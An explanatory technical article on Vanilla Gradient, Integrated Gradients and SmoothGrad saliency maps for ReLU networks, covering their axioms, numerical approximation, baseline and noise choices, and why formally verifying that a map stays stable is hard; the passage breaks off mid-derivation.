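# Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and why their stability is hard to verify formally

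## What a saliency map is and what it means to verify one

A saliency map, or attribution, is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a neural network, meant to measure how much each feature matters to the network's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, so the scores form a second image of the same size. A person can lay it over a photograph of a dog to see whether the high scores fall on the dog or on the grass behind it. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two widely used methods for computing saliency maps, both average the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line that ends at the input, and SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the input with random noise added.

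Engineers use these maps to check that a classifier relied on the right part of an image. Munakata, Urban and colleagues argue in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* that in safety-critical work, a correct label reached on the wrong basis should not pass. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a map can give false confidence in a bad model if it changes when the image barely does. Spot checks cannot rule out such a change for every nearby image, so people look for proof.

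### The class score and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores because of a related experiment, in which they generated images to maximise a given class. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen, and they wanted images that raised the "dog" score itself.

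The argument for using the gradient begins with a linear model. If the score is w·x + b, the size of each weight in w measures how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image x0, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score at x0. Vanilla Gradient, the simplest saliency map, is this list of partial derivatives. A large entry marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Computing the map takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields all the entries.

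Simonyan and colleagues displayed absolute values, and for colour images they kept the largest one across the colour channels. Munakata and colleagues kept the signs in their experiments. The choice matters little for stability, because if no signed score changes by more than some amount, then neither does any absolute value or the largest of several absolute values. The converse is false, since a score can change from +1 to −1 while its absolute value stays the same.

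The 2013 paper also offers some evidence that these maps show where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used thresholded maps to start a colour segmentation, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in an object-localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 percent against the winner's 29.9 percent, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. These errors are averages over a test set, and they did not test whether the map for a single image stays similar when that image changes slightly.

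The networks here are ReLU networks. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result z through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. It multiplies by the weights at a weighted sum, and at a ReLU it multiplies by 1 if z was positive and by 0 otherwise. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four ReLUs received the values 1, 0, −1 and −10. When gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 reach them during backpropagation, they pass back 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

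The smallest network that shows the difficulties has two input features and one ReLU:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Here f is the class score, and the numbers come from direct calculation, not a published experiment. At the input (1, 1), the unit receives z = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it is on and the score is 1. The backward pass starts with 1, multiplies by 1 at the ReLU and by the weights 1 and 1 at the sum, and gives the map (1, 1). At (0.3, 0.3), the unit receives −0.4, so the score is 0, the ReLU multiplies by 0, and the map is (0, 0). Vanilla Gradient takes only these two values, (1, 1) where x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and (0, 0) where the sum is below 1.

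### Activation patterns and activation regions

An input's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off for that input. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. The network in the running example has one unit and therefore two patterns, and its two regions are the half-planes on either side of the line x1 + x2 = 1.

The gradient is constant inside a region, and a formula makes the reason visible. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1 and W2, and output weights v. Its gradient at x is

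W1ᵀ D1 W2ᵀ D2 v

where D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The input x appears nowhere in this product except through D1 and D2. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same D1 and D2, so they have the same gradient, whatever the distance between them.

The regions are also convex. Each first-layer unit's state corresponds to a linear inequality in x, and the same is true of a unit in a later layer once the states of the earlier units are fixed. A region is the set of points that satisfy all these inequalities, so it is convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves this for every ReLU network.

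At the border between two regions, at least one unit switches, an entry of D1 or D2 changes between 0 and 1, and the gradient can jump even though the score is continuous. In the running example network, moving from (0.499, 0.499) to (0.501, 0.501) raises the score only from 0 to 0.002 but changes the map from (0, 0) to (1, 1). So a guarantee that the score is steady near an input does not imply that the map is steady there.

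The gradient does not always jump at the border between two activation regions. If every unit in a later layer is off, switching a unit in an earlier layer changes nothing, so many activation regions share one gradient. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions, the larger pieces on which the gradient is constant, and criticize much of the literature for conflating the two. They also show that for typical weights most activation regions have their own gradients, so a method that treats every border as a possible jump is usually close to correct.

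The derivative does not exist on the border itself, so software has to follow a convention. The backward rule of Simonyan and colleagues multiplies by 1 only when z is strictly positive, so it returns (0, 0) on the line x1 + x2 = 1. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts a unit with z = 0 as on, and Hanin and Rolnick leave the borders out of every region. The choice hardly matters in tests on random inputs, which almost never land exactly on a border. But a proof about all inputs includes the borders, so it must use the same convention as the software.

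A network with n units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but most of them impose contradictory constraints that no input satisfies. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions that a two-dimensional slice of input space passes through. They found roughly n²/2, and this number changed little during training. For 60 units, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with more than 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns. However, the count covers only a two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional input space. Their theoretical bound has the number of input features in its exponent, and it is 2ⁿ when the network has no more units than input features.

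Not every modern network has this structure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in current designs. These functions bend gradually where a ReLU has a corner, so the gradients of networks that use them vary continuously and are not constant over any region. The paper's experiments include four such networks, among them the image transformer ViT-Base. They also include ResNet101, an image network that is piecewise linear, so the account above applies to it.

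### Two inputs, two boxes

A saliency map is stable around a given input if it changes by no more than a stated amount across a perturbation set, which is a chosen set of nearby inputs. A common choice is a box, in which each feature may move up or down by at most a fixed radius, such as 0.2.

The box around (1, 1) runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in each feature. The sum x1 + x2 has its minimum, 1.6, at the lower left corner, so z is at least 0.6 and the unit stays on throughout the box. The map is therefore always (1, 1), and its change is zero.

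The box around (0.6, 0.6) runs from 0.4 to 0.8 in each coordinate. At the centre, z is 0.2 and the map is (1, 1), as at the first input. At the corner (0.4, 0.4), z is −0.2, the unit is off and the map is (0, 0), so both scores have changed by 1. Each score can only be 0 or 1, so the map fails any stability requirement that limits the change in each score to less than 1 and passes any that allows a change of 1 or more.

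The maps at the two centres are identical, so they don't show which one is fragile. Fragility depends on the distance from the centre to the border. For an input (a, a) with a above 0.5, the map is constant over every box of radius less than a − 0.5. This limit is 0.5 for the first input and 0.1 for the second.

### Testing and verification

The usual way to check stability is to draw some inputs from the box, compute the map at each, and look for a change. In the box around (0.6, 0.6), the unit is off in a triangle that covers one eighth of the area. Ten random draws all miss the triangle with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26 percent, and the tester then wrongly reports a stable map. If the centre moves to (0.69, 0.69) and the radius stays the same, the triangle covers only 1/800 of the box, and a hundred random draws all miss it about 88 percent of the time. A tester can search more cleverly,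 for instance by moving towards inputs with lower scores, but failing to find a change still doesn't prove that the map is stable.

Verification covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. Singh and colleagues describe a verification problem by a precondition, which fixes the set of inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the permitted behaviour. Most work on neural networks puts the postcondition on the output, for example that the label stays the same. For saliency maps, the postcondition is on the gradient, and the verifier, the program that attempts the proof, must show that every gradient that occurs in the set is permitted. It may return a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property, such as (0.4, 0.4) in the second box. Many verifiers can also return "unknown".

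A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. The running network is small enough to verify by hand with a method that is both. The method splits the problem into two cases, unit on and unit off. If the unit is on, the map is (1, 1) and there is nothing to check. If it is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 1. In the box around (1, 1), both features are at least 0.8, and adding these two inequalities gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6. This contradicts x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so the off case cannot occur and the map is stable. In the box around (0.6, 0.6), the same addition gives only x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8, which is no contradiction. Any point that satisfies all the inequalities is an input at which the unit is off.

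*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, a verifier with a sound and complete procedure that applies this kind of case analysis to networks with many units. When a case cannot occur, Marabou can write out the contradiction as a certificate, which a separate checker confirms, so a user need not trust the whole solver. Applying this method to a saliency map requires expressing the backward pass as constraints too, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that linear inequalities with yes/no variables are enough for that.

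The number of cases to check can double with every unit. Singh and colleagues note that checking whether a ReLU network keeps its label over a set of inputs is already NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Faster verifiers give up completeness. The simplest propagates lower and upper bounds for each unit through the network without tracking how the units depend on one another.

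A network with a single input x shows how a verifier can lose precision by ignoring the relationship between units. Let one unit compute max(0, 4x) and another max(0, 3x), and let the output be a ReLU applied to the first minus the second. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, every unit is on, the output equals x, and the gradient is always 1. The two hidden units range from 3.2 to 4.8 and from 2.4 to 3.6, and subtracting these ranges as if they were unrelated gives −0.4 to 2.4 for the input to the last ReLU. Those bounds allow the last unit to be off, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the saliency map never changes. The verifier is still sound, because it has certified nothing false. Case analysis shows that the last unit is always on, because it could be off only if 4x − 3x were zero or less, and x is at least 0.8.

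Researchers have asked more than one verification question about Vanilla Gradient. In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the network must classify an input in a certain way if the input produces a certain map. Munakata and colleagues ask whether the map stays stable when the input changes, and they present their method as the first to verify this. They change an image's brightness, shift it and cover part of it with a patch, working through the activation regions one at a time. The gradient is constant within each region, so one sample is enough to check a whole region when the map should stay the same, as under a change of brightness. Their guarantee covers only combinations of these changes, not arbitrary pixel noise. Even so, the median computing time grew exponentially with the number of units, on networks of 100 to 14,824 units. They studied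 only the plain gradient and left gradient smoothing and line integrals, the operations behind SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, to future work.

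## How to compute Integrated Gradients and check the result

Vanilla Gradient depends only on the slope of the class score at the input, and that slope can be zero for a feature that did a great deal to raise the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the problem with a network that has a single feature:

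f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for every larger x. At x = 2 the function is flat, or saturated, so the gradient is 0 and Vanilla Gradient gives the feature a score of 0, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x dropped to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline to the input. With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

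### The formula and the procedure

For a class score f, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average of the partial derivative along the path. The factor in front converts this average into an amount of class score.

For the running network, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with baseline (0, 0), direct calculation gives a closed form. At the point (αx1, αx2) the unit receives α(x1 + x2) − 1. If x1 + x2 exceeds 1, the unit switches on at α = 1/(x1 + x2) and stays on for the rest of the line. Both partial derivatives are 0 before that point and 1 after it, so

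IG₁ = x1 − x1/(x1 + x2)

IG₂ = x2 − x2/(x1 + x2)

If x1 + x2 is 1 or less, both scores are 0. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) at (1.2, 1.2), whereas Vanilla Gradient gives (1, 1) at both.

Computing an Integrated Gradients map for an image classifier starts with choosing a class score and a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as softmax probabilities, and explained the class with the highest output. The formula also works for raw class scores, which have the advantage of being piecewise linear on a ReLU network. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black baseline.

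A large network has no handy closed form, so software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

This is a right-hand sum, because it takes the gradient at the right end of each step. Every term needs a backward pass, so a map with m = 100 takes about a hundred times as much computation as Vanilla Gradient, although the software can process the points in batches. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advised users to compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and raise m if the two don't match.

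At (1.2, 1.2) on the running example network, the unit switches on about 42 percent of the way along the line. With m = 2, both sample points lie past that point, and each score is 1.2 instead of the exact value, 0.7. With m = 4, three of the four sample points lie past it, and each score is 0.9. With m = 10, each score is 0.72. The recommended check catches these errors because the scores sum to 2.4, 1.8 and 1.44, while the true change in f is 1.4.

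### The axioms and a proof of completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their formula with axioms because they could not find an experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a bad model. One common test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the class score drops. But the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the class score.

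Their sensitivity axiom concerns an input and a baseline that differ in one feature and produce different outputs. That feature must then get a nonzero score, and Vanilla Gradient violates this in the saturation example. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function. DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two methods that send finite differences backwards through the network instead of derivatives, do not, because the chain rule fails for finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks:

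max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two have equal outputs for every input, but both of the other methods give them different maps at the input (3, 1). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives them the same map there, (1.5, −0.5).

Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). When the class score at the baseline is close to zero, they add up to approximately f(x), so Sundararajan and colleagues read each score as a share of the prediction. In a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 percent of one prediction and all other pairs for −3 percent.

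The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the class score along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the Integrated Gradients scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). This step is valid for a ReLU network because g is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces. Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ makes every other score zero, so that feature gets the entire difference.

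The original paper assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, but it rises from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas's proof assumes that f is differentiable at almost every point of the line and that it magnifies changes in its input by at most some fixed factor, as every ReLU network does.

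A line can violate that last condition by running along a border between activation regions. For max(x1, x2), the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on such a border, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it. Software still returns an answer. If the network computes the maximum as max(0, x1 − x2) + x2, backpropagation gives the map (0, 1) when a unit with z = 0 counts as off, and (1, 0) when it counts as on. Both maps pass the completeness check because they add up to the correct total of 1, even though each gives all the attribution to one of two features that play identical roles.

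### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. A path method integrates the gradient along a curve from the baseline to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and what is often called the dummy axiom. Linearity requires the map of a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. They also claimed that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features get equal scores if their values agree in both the input and the baseline.

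Neither claim holds as stated. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traces the problem with the claim about path methods to the claim's source, a theorem about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, a larger demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem also covers only curves along which each feature moves in one direction, and averages over such curves. But a class score can fall when a pixel brightens, so a saliency map must allow negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, path methods whose curves double back also satisfy all four axioms.

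One example for the running network is a curve that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes straight to (1, 1). Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) adds 1 to the score of x2. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 1) subtracts 1 from the score of x1. The unit is off along the other two sides, which add nothing, and the final diagonal adds 0.5 to each score. The resulting map, (−0.5, 1.5), is complete because the scores sum to 1, but x1 has a negative score even though raising x1 never lowers f. No curve along which both features only increase could produce this map, nor could an average of such curves. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when f never falls on the way from baseline to input.

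The symmetry claim fails for a different reason. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have equal values at both ends. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in that case and bends in all others, so it preserves symmetry but still differs from Integrated Gradients. They called it artificial and saw no reason to use it instead of a straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, published the same year (2021), offers a practical alternative. It replaces the straight line with an adaptive path to reduce noise in the map, and it includes a proof that this path also preserves symmetry.

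In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved that other sets of axioms do single out the method. One theorem shows that Integrated Gradients is the only path method with one-directional curves that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Under affine scale invariance, converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, leaves the map unchanged, provided that the input, the baseline and the network are all converted. Another theorem, which does not assume a path, combines completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom with a rule for comparing features. Under this rule, if one function is nowhere steeper in one feature than a second function is in another feature, the first feature's score per unit of change must not be larger than the second's.

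How much these theorems matter depends on whether a user wants the axioms. The Shapley value, the best-known competitor, switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the effect over all possible orders. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, the feature that limits it, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that a preference between these answers is somewhat subjective, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one method is best. The theorems establish little about stability, because none of the axioms limits how much the attribution map can change when the input changes.

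### Exact scores on a ReLU network

Integrated Gradients can be computed exactly for a ReLU network and a fixed input. The line from the baseline to the input passes through a finite number of activation regions, and the gradient is constant in each, so the integral is a finite sum. The main step is finding where the line crosses from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) gave an algorithm for this, ExactLine, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*.

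ExactLine processes the network layer by layer. The value a first-layer unit receives changes linearly along the line, so it crosses zero at most once. If the unit receives q at the baseline and r at the input, the crossing is at α = −q/(r − q), and it counts if α lies between 0 and 1. These crossings cut the line into segments. Within each segment, the values arriving at the second layer are again linear in α, so the same formula finds the crossings that divide it further. After the last layer, the program takes one gradient at the midpoint of each segment, multiplies it by the change in each feature over that segment, and adds up the results.

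For the running example network with input (1.2, 1.2), the unit receives −1 at the baseline and 1.4 at the input. This value crosses zero 1/2.4, or about 0.417, of the way along the path. The gradient is (0, 0) before the crossing and (1, 1) after it. Each feature increases by 0.7 after the crossing, so the attribution map is (0.7, 0.7).

The number of segments stays manageable because a line has only one dimension. With l layers of d units each, the number grows at most in proportion to dˡ, which is polynomial in the width for a fixed depth. In practice, most units never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, it took over an hour, mainly because of layers that take the maximum over large groups of values.

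They used the exact scores to test the usual approximation on three convolutional networks for CIFAR10, a set of small colour images. For each test image, they found a number of steps at which the scores added up to roughly the right total, as the 2017 paper recommends, and compared the individual scores with the exact ones. The mean relative errors ranged from 24 to 45 percent. They then counted how many steps it took for the error in the individual scores to fall below 5 percent and stay there for five more step counts.

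| CIFAR10 network | Mean error once the total matched | Steps for 5% error, left-hand sum | Steps for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

These averages all fall within the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues gave, so the experiment does not refute that range. But it shows that 20 steps would rarely have been enough on these networks, and that a matching total is a poor signal to stop. The averages are also somewhat too low, because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps.

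### Why a correct total can hide wrong scores

Completeness is a single equation, and a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 features. Errors in different scores can cancel in the sum. Take the network

h(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − 0.4) − max(0, x2 − 0.4)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both units switch on 40 percent of the way along the line, so the exact map is (0.6, −0.6). A right-hand sum with two steps gives (1, −1), and one with four steps gives (0.75, −0.75). The total is exactly 0 in every case, as it should be, so a user who relies on the total would accept the two-step map, where each score is off by two thirds.

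In a left-hand or right-hand sum, the error of each individual score is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/m times the sum of the sizes of the jumps that the partial derivative makes along the line. In the running example, the partial derivative makes one jump of size 1, so the error at (1.2, 1.2) is at most 1.2/m. If the line has thousands of segments, the jumps can add up to a large number, and m has to grow with that number to keep the bound small.

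The error also doesn't always shrink steadily as steps are added. At (1.2, 1.2), a right-hand sum gives 0.72 with five steps, 0.8 with six and 0.857 with seven. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw this in their networks, where five steps could be very accurate by chance while four or six were very poor, so they required the error to stay low over several step counts.

They recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the left-hand and right-hand sums and needed 20 to 40 percent fewer steps per image on average. It is not always better, because it is designed for gradients that change smoothly, and the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. With ten steps at (1.2, 1.2), the left-hand sum gives 0.6, the right-hand sum 0.72 and the trapezoidal rule 0.66, so the right-hand sum is closest to 0.7. Every network in their experiment had some images on which the trapezoidal rule did worse than the other rules.

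They also recommend computing exact maps for a set of test images before deployment, finding how many steps are needed for the required accuracy, and using that number afterwards. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) released a tool for this purpose, described in *SyReNN*. It divided 100 lines into segments in 21 seconds for a small convolutional network and in 616 seconds for a large one. The tool uses floating-point arithmetic, so its segment ends can be slightly misplaced, and a user who needs a strict guarantee would have to modify it to use exact fractions. Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that the official implementation of Integrated Gradients switched to the trapezoidal rule because of their 2019 findings.

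The exact method requires a piecewise linear network. On networks with smooth activation functions, no finite set of segments gives the integral, so users again have to choose m by judgment. A sensible precaution is to compute the map at several values of m and compare both the individual scores and the totals, since each check catches mistakes that the other misses. For the network h, the total is right from the start, but the scores change as m grows. On the running network at (1.2, 1.2), right-hand sums with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps all give 0.72 for each score. The scores appear to have converged, and users can tell that they are still slightly too high only by checking their total, 1.44.

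### How the baseline changes the map

Even an exact map depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one with a class score near zero and no recognisable content. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline for explaining "elephant", traces of the alteration could appear in the map. For object recognition, a black image or an image of random noise meets both conditions. For text networks, which turn each word into a vector, Sundararajan and colleagues used vectors of zeros.

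This advice still leaves a choice of baseline. In the running network, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have a score of exactly 0. For the input (1.2, 1.2), the baseline (0, 0) gives the map (0.7, 0.7). From (1, 0), the unit is on along the whole line, x1 increases by only 0.2 and x2 by 1.2, so the map is (0.2, 1.2). Both maps are exact and complete, but only the first gives the two features equal attributions. A stability guarantee for Integrated Gradients therefore applies only to the baseline for which someone proved it.

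With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get a score of zero however much the network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird.

The way an image is encoded can also change the heatmap. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the second took the same images with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer so that both networks had the same outputs and gradients for every image. Integrated Gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for the two networks when the baseline was a vector of zeros, but identical ones when the baseline was each network's lowest pixel value.

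In the running example, the same shift subtracts 1 from both features, which changes the input from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the network to max(0, u1 + u2 + 1). A baseline of zeros now equals the input, so the map changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0). That baseline was black in the old encoding but is white in the new one. Using (−1, −1), which is black in the new encoding, restores the map to (0.5, 0.5).

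Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to compensate. The checkerboard appeared in the map even when the baseline was the lowest pixel value, because a uniform baseline lacks the pattern and so leaves it in the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding the pattern to the baseline too would have cancelled it. Affine scale invariance assumes that the baseline is transformed in the same way as the input, so in practice a baseline should go through the same preprocessing.

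Some users average the maps from several baselines instead of justifying a single one. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps from a black and a white image, so black pixels can also receive attribution. They also describe work by others that draws baselines from the training images, because plain black and white images look unlike real data. The scores in an averaged map add up to f(x) minus the average class score of the baselines, so a form of completeness still holds. Each additional baseline requires another m gradients.

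## How to compute SmoothGrad and choose its noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so unlike Integrated Gradients it needs no baseline. To motivate the method, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph a very short way in a random direction in input space and plotted the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed sharply, even though the first and last images looked the same to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly.

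Such changes are expected in a ReLU network because the gradient can jump at every border between activation regions. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that these jumps cause the speckle in Vanilla Gradient maps, and that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. They called this a conjecture because the scattered bright pixels might matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

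### The formula and the original evidence

For a class score f, the SmoothGrad score of feature i is

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a noise vector with one entry per feature, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user fixes the class, draws n noise vectors, adds each to a separate copy of the image, runs one backward pass per noisy copy and averages the resulting maps. With n = 50, this takes about 50 times as much computation as Vanilla Gradient.

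In the running example, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), each input's SmoothGrad score is the fraction of noisy copies that switch the unit on. If 46 of 50 copies do, the map is (0.92, 0.92).

Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, an image classifier for ImageNet photographs. They expressed σ as a fraction of the range of input values and found that 10 to 20 percent gave a good balance between sharpening the map and preserving the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. They saw little further change above 50 copies. Copying these settings requires knowing the input range, because 15 percent noise means σ = 0.15 for pixel values from 0 to 1 but about 38 for values from 0 to 255. Later users have chosen other values. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 20 copies and σ = 0.1.

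The evidence for the method was mainly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. For images with two objects, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's to see whether each map highlighted its own object. They had no ground truth to score the maps against and did not measure how much a SmoothGrad map changes when the image changes slightly. Noise of 10 to 20 percent also makes an image visibly grainy, whereas the observation about the pixel concerned images that look identical. That observation is therefore a reason to average over noisy images, but it does not determine how much noise to add.

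### Display choices that change the map

A heatmap usually shows the scores after some processing. Smilkov and colleagues took absolute values for ImageNet because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

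*SmoothGrad*'s formula averages signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, also gives a version that takes absolute values before averaging, which can produce a very different result. For example, the one-feature network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 0, about half the noisy copies fall on each side, so the signed average is close to 0, while the average of the absolute values is 1.

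The display also affects stability. Capping scores at a percentile of the map or taking absolute values after averaging cannot enlarge the largest change in a score, but rescaling the map to fill the colour range can. If the cap is 0.01 and the software divides by it, a change of 0.005 in one score covers half the colour scale. Anyone claiming stability should therefore say whether the claim applies to the raw scores or to the picture.

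### Fresh noise, frozen noise and the expected map

The name SmoothGrad can refer to three different quantities. If the software draws new noise for every map, the result is random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. For the network in the running example at (1, 1), with σ = 0.5 and n = 50, the scores typically differ by about 0.05 between runs. A tester who compares two inputs using fresh noise for each would therefore see a change even if the inputs were identical.

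With frozen noise, the software draws the n vectors once and reuses them for every input. SmoothGrad is then a deterministic function that produces one map per input. To reuse the same noise, the program has to store the vectors or reset the random seed before every map. If it sets the seed only at startup, the second map uses different noise from the first.

A frozen-noise map of a ReLU network is still piecewise constant. Suppose n = 4 and the two entries of each noise vector add up to 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 and −1.2. At both (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8), the unit is on for three of the four noisy copies of the input, so the map is (0.75, 0.75). At (0.6, 0.6), it is on for only two, so the map is (0.5, 0.5). The drop occurs at (0.7, 0.7), where the copy with −0.4 crosses the border. Averaging replaces one jump of size 1 with four jumps of size 1/4 at different places. Because the pieces are still constant,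 linear constraints with yes/no variables can in principle describe this version, but they need a copy of the network for each noise vector.

The expected map is the average over all possible noise vectors, weighted by their probability. It is deterministic and continuous, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Most theorems about SmoothGrad concern this expected map, including the probabilistic certificates for a variant called Sparsified SmoothGrad. Users, however, see an average over a few dozen noisy copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses different symbols for the sample average and the expected value.

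### The expected map is the gradient of a blurred network

Let fσ(x) be the average class score over all noisy copies of x:

fσ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

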